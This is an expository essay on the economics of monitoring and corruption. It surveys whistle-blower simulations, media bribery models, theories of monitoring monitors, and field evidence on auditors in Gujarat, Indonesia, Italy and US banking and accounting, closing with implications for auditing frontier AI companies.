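*Modelling the Impact of Organization Structure and Whistle-Blowers on Intra-Organizational Corruption Contagion* (Nekovee and Pinto, 2017) uses a simulation to study how many employees need to be willing to report corruption, treating that willingness as a fixed trait. The simulation adapts a model of how rumours spread. One corrupt employee tries to recruit his boss and direct subordinates, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability. Recruits then do the same. If a corrupt employee approaches a whistle-blower, the organisation immediately replaces the corrupt employee with an innocent person.

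In Nekovee and Pinto's model of a six-level hierarchy, corruption dies out without whistle-blowers unless each corrupt attempt has at least about a 38% chance of success. Whistle-blowers make little difference when they are fewer than 5% of staff, but above that level they raise this threshold and can prevent widespread corruption. When each attempt has a 60% chance of success, corruption falls sharply only once about a quarter of the staff are whistle-blowers.

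The 5% figure depends a good deal on the setup of the simulation. The paper plots this threshold for whistle-blower shares of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, so the effect could begin anywhere between 1% and 10%. There may be no sudden change. Leaving aside who sits where in the hierarchy, if 5% of employees are whistle-blowers, the average attempt succeeds 5% less often, which should raise the threshold from 38% to 40%. It should reach about 42% with 10% whistle-blowers and about 48% with 20%. On this rough calculation the effect grows steadily, and 5% may be where it becomes visible on a graph.

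Ordinary employees also stop much of the corruption that would otherwise be left to whistle-blowers. At least in the first set of runs, a corrupt employee always turns honest if an ordinary colleague refuses him. A whistle-blower therefore adds less than in an organisation where corrupt people ignore a refusal and try someone else.

More realistic assumptions could raise or lower the number of whistle-blowers an organisation needs. It might need more because managers ignore many reports and some employers retaliate. Friendships between departments could also let corruption bypass whistle-blowers, whereas in a strict hierarchy a whistle-blower can cut off everyone below her. But fewer might be enough because a real report may start an investigation that exposes everyone involved, while each report in the simulation removes only one person. Whistle-blowers might also do more good in the middle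 of the hierarchy, and the simulation places them at random, which puts about three-quarters of them at the bottom. Nekovee and Pinto suggest 5% as a target that employers could reach, but they did not fit the model to any real workplace. If Ercole is right, the share of whistle-blowers isn't fixed, because people who would speak up alongside others stay silent when they expect to be alone.

### The price of a silent press

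If nobody inside an organization will listen to an employee, she can take her evidence to a newspaper. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) ask when a government can afford to bribe every outlet that has evidence against it.

Suppose four outlets have the same story, and that it is worth 30 to an outlet that publishes it alone. If all four publish, they share the audience and earn 7.50 each. A politician who wants to suppress the story has to pay each outlet 30 rather than 7.50, because any outlet could earn 30 by publishing alone if the other three had agreed to keep quiet. Paying only three would not work, because the fourth would publish.

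Suppose a scoop is worth 30 to an outlet and a politician stands to lose 100 if the story comes out. He can bribe three outlets for 90 but not four for 120. In general, he can silence *n* outlets only if *n* times the value of the scoop is no more than what he has to lose. If bribes lose a fifth of their value before reaching the outlets, he must pay 37.50 for each and can afford only two.

This works only if the outlets are independent of each other. Someone who owns all four can sell the scoop to the same audience only once, so the scoop is worth 30 to him and a payment of 30 buys his silence.

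| Who has the story | Price of silence | Affordable with 100 at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Three outlets with separate owners | 90 | Yes |
| Four outlets with separate owners | 120 | No |
| Four outlets, two of which share an owner | 90 | Yes |
| Four outlets with one owner | 30 | Yes |
| One outlet out of four | 30 | Yes |

After one merger, the politician can afford to buy the outlets' silence, even though readers still see four titles. The harm is smaller if the merged outlets serve different regions, because their owner would give up a scoop in each region and want payment for all of them. But an owner with other businesses may cost less to silence than the table suggests. If the government can withhold a contract worth 30 from him, it may not have to pay him anything. Outsiders seldom learn how much such silence costs, although there are records of the bribes that Peru's government paid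 to media owners in the 1990s.

The last row of the table matters most to a source. Competition protects a story only once several outlets have the evidence. If they all depend on one whistle-blower, the politician needs to silence only her. She can make the story harder to suppress by giving it to all four outlets at once. But if checking it costs each outlet 10, none will do so, because a quarter share is worth only 7.50. Competition therefore makes a checked story more expensive to suppress, but it can also make outlets less likely to check the story at all.

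### Who monitors the monitor

Regulators who handle complaints also need watching. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to guard wives because the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. It then turns to Plato, who thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight.

Hurwicz's solution was to arrange the monitors in a circle. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) describes a version in which B monitors A, C monitors how well B does it, A monitors C, and so on round the circle, leaving nobody unmonitored. Hurwicz believed that some people, whom he called "intervenors", monitor honestly out of conscience, but he argued that monitoring could succeed without them. He did not analyse the circle formally.

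Strulovici objects that the argument for the circle leaves out bribes between monitors. Suppose A faces a penalty of 100 if B exposes him. B's reward for exposing him has to be at least 100, or A could offer her more to keep quiet. But the reward also tempts her to invent accusations. If C exposes one invented accusation in three, and B then loses the reward, her penalty has to be at least 200 to deter her. C in turn needs a reward of at least 200 for exposing B and a penalty of at least 400 for false accusations. A monitors C, so by the same reasoning he needs a penalty of at least 800, although the example started by giving him a penalty of 100. If the monitors were in a line instead, with A first, the tenth would need a penalty of at least 51,200.

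These numbers are invented, but Strulovici argues more generally that the rewards have to grow without limit. This result depends heavily on how easily monitors can pay each other. If bribes in this example lost half their value in transfer, B would need a reward of only 50, her penalty would again be 100, and the rewards and penalties would stop growing.

Strulovici's main argument holds even if nobody takes bribes. A sports body gives two samples of an athlete's blood to two laboratories, one after the other. The second laboratory uses up the last of the evidence, so nobody can contradict its report. It has no reason to pay for a proper test and can report whatever suits it. Because the second report won't depend on what is in the blood, the sports body can't use it to reward the first laboratory for telling the truth or punish it for lying. The first laboratory knows this, so it has no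 reason to test properly either.

Strulovici proves that nobody learns anything if investigators don't care about the truth, work one after another and have limited evidence, and the truth will never come out some other way. No scheme of rewards and penalties can change this. Even if laboratories had 1,000 samples to test in turn, the one with the last sample could report whatever it liked. Its report would therefore be no check on the laboratory before it, which could do the same, and so on back to the first.

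When anyone can recheck the evidence, as with a mathematical proof, self-interested investigators can find the truth if the principal rewards those whose reports are supported by later findings and penalises the others. But rechecking does not help if the evidence was bad from the start. Police in Germany, Austria and France found one woman's DNA at 40 crime scenes over fifteen years and mistook her for a serial killer, because their cotton swabs had been contaminated at the factory where she worked.

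One honest investigator can make the others honest too. If everyone knows that the second laboratory tells the truth, the sports body can punish the first whenever the two disagree. Even a one-in-ten chance that the second is honest may be enough, if the stakes are about ten times as high. But an honest laboratory has this effect only if the others believe there is such a chance.

The sports body could instead have the laboratories test at the same time and pay them only if their results match. But the laboratories might agree on a result in advance, or the sports body might tell them which result it wants, so somebody would have to monitor the sports body. In Besley and Prat's model, newspapers have the opposite incentive, because a newspaper that publishes a story the others suppress gets the scoop.

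*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) avoids the problem by having the principal arrange some violations herself. She secretly asks some of the people being monitored to break the rules, then checks whether the monitor reports them. She doesn't need anyone else to tell her about these violations because she already knows of them, as an airport manager does when she has a fake weapon packed in a suitcase.

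Planted violations can deter bribery as well as laziness. With the figures from the starting case of the no-bribe condition, the monitor does better to refuse bribes once about 35% of the violators he meets are decoys, provided that the principal takes back any bribe a decoy paid. The principal then needs roughly one decoy for every two real violators, which is a small number if violations are rare and a large one if they are common.

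According to Strulovici, such a scheme requires a principal who can fake violations with little harm to society, keeps to the plan, and does not collude with the people she is testing. Planting a fake weapon in a suitcase does no harm, but planting a hidden flaw in a bridge could. The decoys must also keep the secret, because a monitor who is tipped off can report every test and take bribes from everyone else to stay silent.

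Hurwicz and Strulovici disagree only when monitors can trade favours or when each test uses up evidence. In those cases, the group needs at least one monitor whom the others believe may be honest. If monitors can't bribe each other and can examine the evidence as often as they like, Strulovici's own results allow self-interested monitors to find the truth. Rahman's scheme can work without honest monitors, but it needs an honest principal.

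Testing a monitor with decoys also requires that the monitor can't tell a decoy from a real case. A sports body can send a laboratory spiked and clean samples under false names, which gives the laboratory reason to test every sample properly, including the last real one. This won't work for a unique event. Strulovici's example is the fire that destroyed the German parliament building in 1933. All but one of the Nazi stormtroopers whom some historians blame died in the purge of 1934, the forensic evidence is gone, and a historian who later argued that one man had acted alone kept a contrary affidavit hidden until his death. Nobody could have used a decoy to test that historian's honesty, because he would have known which fire was real.

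## Field and natural experiments on auditors and inspectors

Models can show when a bribe or a threat would be worthwhile, but not how often real monitors give in. This is hard to measure because a monitor who conceals violations leaves no record of them. A few field studies have got around this by having someone else repeat the monitor's measurements. The most thorough took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

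### Strict rules and invented readings

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An auditor was supposed to visit each plant in three seasons of the year, sample its waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different way of hiring these firms (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

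The court's written rules look strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants could become void. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

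Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the samples they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old rules during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The board believed that the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry sued to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board never followed up on the audits, but lost.

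Certification showed that an auditor could measure pollution, but not that he had done so. Rotation made a plant change auditors every three years, but the plant chose the replacement and could pick another auditor known to be lenient. Auditors had little reason to fear losing their certificates because nobody repeated their measurements. In the no-bribe condition, the penalty *P* was large but the rate of successful checks, *q*, was close to zero.

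### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which ran for two years from 2009.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting the plants unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned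 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, while the average stayed at 45,000.

The colleges were certified to audit only a more heavily polluting class of plant, so they could not audit these plants themselves and had no clients to lose. Duflo and colleagues compare the back-checks to Rahman's planted violations, because pollution varies on its own and the principal can find out the pollution level separately.

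Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. In the back-checks, 59% of readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-checks did. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, possibly because inventing a reading just below the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a clean plant.

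The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. The figures below follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. The last row is a rough calculation because pollution can change between two honest readings.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks that met the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' readings that met the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Difference, as false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
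| Share of violations missing from auditors' reports | 65% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors reported about six in seven violations, up from about one in three under the old rules.

The 29% figure may understate the problem in Gujarat as a whole. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, and those auditors had volunteered for a scheme with back-checks. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules.

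### The same auditors under two systems

Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system worked only by attracting more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second). Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if the plant was under the new system, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms.

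The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest because they were earning more or knew that researchers were studying them, since either should have improved their reports at all their plants. The auditors could evidently report violations and chose when to do so.

The evidence is weaker when the comparison accounts for actual pollution. Only about 1,100 readings had a matching back-check. Within the same firm, the new system removed about half of the usual understatement in these readings. If the system had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. But the plants under the new system were, if anything, cleaner, so their pollution can't easily explain why the same firms reported higher readings there.

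The experiment provides less evidence about unconscious bias. An auditor who writes down a measurement he never took knows he is making it up, and someone can catch him by measuring again. Auditors who take honest measurements but judge them in the client's favour might respond differently to the same reform.

### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, central payment, back-checks or pay for accuracy. Testing each part separately would have taken more plants than the two regions had. Of the six controls over a monitor, the package took selection, payment and dismissal away from the plants at once, and it added a new check on the auditors.

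Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would be a weak threat if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. These arguments are plausible, but a government that copied only the cheapest part could not cite the experiment as evidence that this part would work alone.

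Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) just as the pay scheme began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. The timing suggests that the money mattered. But the researchers had first explained the scheme by applying the formula to each auditor's readings from the previous year, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning that someone was scoring their accuracy. The other parts of the system seem to have had some effect without the pay scheme, because auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the beginning of the first year.

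### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. This result matters most to people living near the plants, but it is less certain than the result on false reports because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for some of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine, since the plants had a history of violations.

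The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The board's leniency toward small violations probably explains this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When an inspection found pollution less than 50% above the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than one case in ten. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than seven cases in ten.

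About three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year under either system, so even honest auditors could not report on them. The effect on pollution was also smaller among the plants that did submit one, which suggests that especially dirty plants had not submitted audits under the old rules.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results cover only two years and might weaken if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

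### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

More monitoring may not help if the extra monitors are corrupt too, because a village official could share what he steals with the auditor. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 villages on Java that were about to build gravel roads with money from a national programme. Each village started with about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Before building began, some villages, chosen at random, learned that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting in the village.

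To estimate how much money went missing, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road and measure the sand, rock and gravel. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, used all this to estimate what the road had cost, and compared that with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team built four short roads to measure that loss.

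Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 28% to around 20% of the total. The reduction came from the threat of being audited rather than from corrections by the auditors. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit.

A fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. Auditors gave a village's administration worse scores where more money had disappeared, so they were not simply taking bribes. But most of their findings concerned procedure, such as an expenditure ledger kept incorrectly or a missing tender document. They found some fault in 90% of villages but rarely had proof of theft. The audit rate can therefore be 100% while *q*, which counts only the checks that expose a violation, is much lower. Punishment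 also mattered, as the estimates imply that a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

Officials may also have found another way to profit, by giving relatives paid work. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These differences are large, since only 30% of households had such work overall. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not family ties. Relatives might instead have been hired because they were more reliable workers. Olken finds some evidence against this, since audits did not lead to more hiring of workers with other close social ties, but he doesn't regard the question as settled.

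### Villagers as monitors

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Village officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided who got one. In some villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations. In others, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form that villagers could return in a sealed box, and a member of the team read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

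Attendance rose by about 15 people per meeting with the invitations alone, and corruption came up more often. But neither version clearly reduced the total missing money, since the estimated reductions of 1.5 to 3 percentage points could be due to chance.

The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no effect on missing materials. Olken thinks the likely reason is that workers came to the meetings to claim money that officials had kept from them. Missing gravel harmed everyone a little, so each villager could leave it to somebody else to complain. The difference did not arise because wages were easier to watch, since villagers' suspicions about corruption matched the missing spending on materials better than the missing wages.

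The comment forms reduced missing spending by about 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took them home, but not when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The comments that came back through the heads were more favourable, probably because the heads had given the forms to people who supported the project. Anonymity protected villagers who wrote comments, but officials could still influence who received a form.

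Adding the forms to the invitations did not make meetings more likely to discuss corruption. It did make serious responses more likely, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, though these remained rare. Olken suggests that villagers who had heard the summary knew that others agreed with them and were more willing to side with someone who complained. Ercole's hospital colleagues face the same problem when they must decide whether to back a report without knowing what the others will do.

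### Italian auditors drawn by lot

Gujarat's experiment lasted two years and combined several reforms. Italy's reform of August 2011 applied across most of the country and mainly changed how municipal auditors are chosen, replacing the mayor's choice with a lottery. These auditors review a municipality's accounts and advise it on its budget over a three-year term. The national government wanted stricter oversight because it was under pressure to reduce its debt during the European debt crisis, and local deficits count towards the national budget. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) studies the reform's effects.

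Each municipality switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. The dates depended on old appointment cycles that mayors could not alter, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with similar ones that had not yet switched.

The lottery ended many close relationships between auditors and the municipalities they audited. After the reform, the share of auditors living in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, the share serving a second term from 57% to 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician from 7% to 1%. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the pool.

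Municipalities with a randomly chosen auditor repaid 9% more debt and increased their budget surplus by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting more revenue, with local property tax revenue rising by over 20%. The increase came from taxing more property, not from higher tax rates, and the effect was stronger where many buildings were undeclared. Vannutelli suggests that mayors had tolerated tax evasion by local voters and that stricter auditors made this harder to continue.

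The improvement was larger where the auditor drawn by lottery lived at least an hour away, and where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in his first term and could still be reappointed. Both results fit the idea that friendship and the prospect of reappointment had made auditors lenient. But these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall effect, because they divide the municipalities into smaller groups that may differ in other ways.

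This study is closer than Gujarat's to a test of random assignment alone, although the reform also ended reappointment and introduced minimum experience requirements. But it has no equivalent of the back-checks, so Vannutelli observes what municipalities did with their budgets, not whether their auditors reported truthfully. Some of the improvement could come from auditors giving better advice rather than being more independent. According to a later version of her abstract, the effects increase with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between an auditor's bias and his knowledge, since a stranger has less reason to protect the mayor but also knows less about the town.

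Municipalities still waiting for their first randomly chosen auditor also improved if they were close to one that had already switched. This spillover was about 60% as large as the main effect. It suggests that mayors changed their behaviour partly in anticipation, and comparing municipalities that had switched with those still waiting could therefore understate the reform's effect.

The lottery had taken control of selection away from the mayors. In December 2019, however, large municipalities and the national government negotiated a partial return to the old system, which gave politicians back the power to appoint the head of each audit committee.

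### Two supervisors for one bank

A principal can also compare monitors by sending them to the same place in turn. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The rotation is fixed in advance, which keeps banks from waiting for a lenient examiner and supervisors from choosing the easy cases. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how federal and state supervisors treat the same banks.

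Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. A bank's rating therefore depended partly on which supervisor's turn it was to examine the bank. Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, and Agarwal and colleagues had no second measurement, comparable to a waste water sample, to check the ratings against. But banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors, which suggests that the leniency did harm.

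Banks did not choose which supervisor examined them at each visit, so shopping for an examiner can't explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient with banks in the hope of a job there. They attribute the difference partly to state supervisors giving weight to the local economy and partly to differences in resources. Monitors can evidently be lenient for reasons that have little to do with private gain. Rotation did not remove the leniency, but it made the difference much easier to detect than if each bank had always had the same supervisor.

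### Nurses with permission to be absent

Someone must still act on an accurate report. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied government nurses in Rajasthan, India, who were often absent from their health centres. A charity recorded their attendance, and the local health administration agreed to cut the pay of those with the worst records.

At first the scheme worked very well, which showed that the nurses would come to work more often when their pay depended on it. After a few months, the health administration began to let them claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count against them. About a year and a half after it began, the scheme no longer had any effect.

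The exemptions made it unnecessary to bribe the charity or tamper with its records. Although the charity was an outside monitor, the administration still decided which absences mattered. None of the six controls over a monitor covers this case, because each concerns what the monitor looks for, finds or reports. A principal who wants outside monitoring to change behaviour also has to keep supervisors from excusing whatever the monitor finds.

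Gujarat's pollution board had a milder form of the same problem, since it rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. Unlike the health administration, it punished the worst violations, and only these fell.

### Fewer firms and less measurable violations

All these studies involved many similar places, from 473 plants to thousands of municipalities, whereas frontier AI development has few companies and few qualified auditors. Some proposals for auditing these companies borrow random assignment or pooled fees, but some of the evidence applies to frontier AI better than the rest.

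Assigning auditors by lottery does less to protect their independence when the pool is small. If three auditors serve the whole industry, each company will meet each of them about once every three years and has reason to stay on good terms with all three. The Italian lottery brought in strangers from a large pool, but a small field may not have any. The threat of exclusion is also weaker in a small pool. Gujarat's new system had more interested auditors than it needed, so it could drop an inaccurate one, but a regulator that dropped one of only three would lose a third of its capacity.

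Small numbers also affect how long an auditor should stay. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as in financial auditing. Vannutelli's finding on expertise supports this. But longer assignments also give the auditor and client more time to exchange favours, so they need closer checking. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to protect, but given recent American experience, they doubt that reputation is enough without regulatory oversight.

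On the other hand, a regulator can more easily check every audit when there are few of them. Suppose each audited plant has a one-in-five chance of a back-check. An auditor who invents readings at ten plants then has an 89% chance of at least one back-check, but one who does so at two plants has only a 36% chance. With few audits, a regulator would have to repeat most of them to create the same risk, but it may be able to afford that. Each of Olken's audits cost about $335, less than 4% of what a typical village spent on its project.

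Measurement is the harder problem. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could test the same outlet by the same method and compare the results with a legal limit. A second team could similarly rerun a fixed test on an AI model if the developer kept the same version available. But rerunning a test would not settle whether an auditor was right to call a company's safeguards adequate, because honest experts might disagree. Paying auditors to agree with the second team on such judgments would encourage them to guess its opinion instead of giving their own. And if auditors checked only what they could measure, companies might behave worse in other areas, as the village officials in Olken's study may have done by hiring relatives.

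Under the old rules in Gujarat, certified auditors subject to rotation and severe penalties still invented readings when the client chose and paid them and nobody repeated their measurements. This is probably the finding least specific to pollution, though it doesn't show that auditors in other industries do the same. A regulator could find out before changing how companies hire their auditors by repeating a sample of ordinary audits without warning, as the researchers did at the plants still under the old rules.

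## Records and laboratory studies of auditors paid by their clients

Researchers can't check company accounts the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat re-measured smoke. The US audit regulator inspects some audits, but mostly those it considers risky, and it reviews the auditor's working papers instead of repeating the audit. So researchers need indirect evidence to test whether auditors favour the clients who pay them. Economists have studied what came to light when companies suddenly lost their auditor, and how ratings and inspection reports vary with who pays for them. Psychologists have tested auditors' judgement in experiments.

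### What an auditor stands to lose

An auditor who reports a problem may lose the client, and that can cost more than one year's fee. An auditor who already knows a business can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer and keep some of the difference as profit. If the auditor also sells the client consulting, that income is at risk too. A US company has to announce a change of auditor, but it can cut a consulting contract without announcing it.

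Reputation, by contrast, encourages independence. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large auditors are more independent because they have more to lose. If an auditor is caught hiding a problem for one client, other clients may leave. The auditor's future business therefore works like the deposit that Becker and Stigler wanted inspectors to pay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all clients are worth the same to an auditor and that an honest report would certainly lose it one of them. If it hides the problem instead, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing that client and half of the others. An auditor with ten other clients loses less on average by hiding the problem. Honesty becomes the better choice only when it has more than 38 others, or more than 190 if the client in question is worth five ordinary ones. An auditor of frontier AI companies might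 have only five clients. If they were all worth the same, the chance of exposure would have to be more than one in three for honesty to be the better choice.

The argument treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker, but a partner whose career depends on one large client may lose more than the firm does when that client leaves. The prospect of future business also gives a firm little reason to report honestly if competition has driven fees down to little more than the cost of the work.

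### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in late 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so on DeAngelo's reasoning the firm should have risked losing Enron rather than its reputation. But Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. When a member of Andersen's standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

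Andersen suffered the loss that DeAngelo described, as its clients left within months. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict unanimously, but by then Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. The prospect of such a loss hadn't protected Enron's shareholders. However, a single failure can't refute a general claim about large auditors, and Andersen may not have been unusually lax. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared Andersen's clients with those of other auditors on eight measures of misreporting between 1998 and 2000, and found no sign that Andersen's were worse.

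### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck and colleagues used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. They compared 353 large US companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that had other auditors. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to expose old problems before they could be blamed for them. Journalists also examined these companies, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The researchers counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, so managers could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they began it.

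The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The normal rate of detection is then a simple ratio:

detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

The counts below follow from the study's published ratios and totals.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Detection rate |
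|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts restated for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Alleged fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Alleged fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on the restatements and the frauds that auditors exposed, because new auditors were well placed to find such problems. They would be less likely to notice price-fixing, which can also lead to a shareholder lawsuit. Combining these two measures gives a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 suggests about 10% were committing such fraud, detected or not. An earlier draft,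 whose abstract appears in FinanceProfessorBlog's *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2013), put the figure at 14.5%.

If the scrutiny missed some fraud among Andersen's former clients, the true detection rate is even lower than 0.33. For example, it would be 0.27 if 80% of their fraud was exposed. Some fraud probably did stay hidden, since about a quarter of these clients kept their old audit partner, who had moved to another firm.

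Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low. Restatements were slightly more common among Andersen's clients before the collapse, at 16.4% against 13.7%. That gap could be due to chance, but if it was real, the detection rate for restatements rises from 0.34 to 0.40. Nervous new auditors may also have insisted on correcting borderline judgements that they would have accepted at another company. The study counts such corrections as hidden misconduct, although honest accountants might disagree about them. The companies settled, so none of the alleged frauds reached a final verdict.

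The estimate from frauds that auditors exposed is fragile because it depends on 21 cases. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59. The restatement figure stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region Dyck and colleagues leave out. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. In those years, restatements and cases brought by the regulator were about equally common in the two groups. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was still 0.63, which could be chance but makes the 0.47 in the table less convincing.

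About four-fifths of the companies that Andersen didn't audit used one of the other four big firms, so a great deal of misconduct stayed hidden even where the auditor had a large reputation to protect. The study can't show whether those auditors kept quiet or missed it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that auditors were not the main detectors even of the frauds that surfaced.

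### Ratings paid for by borrowers or investors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P began charging issuers instead of investors. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when investors paid, and rose to the same level after issuers began to pay. The rise occurred only among bonds from which S&P could expect higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a favourable rating.

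This looks like bias, although the comparison can't establish which agency was right before 1974. A better test is whether the ratings predicted defaults. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that once issuers paid agencies, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to those of agencies still charging investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. Issuers might have shared more information with an agency they were paying. Both explanations could be partly true, as an agency can learn more about a company and still rate it too highly.

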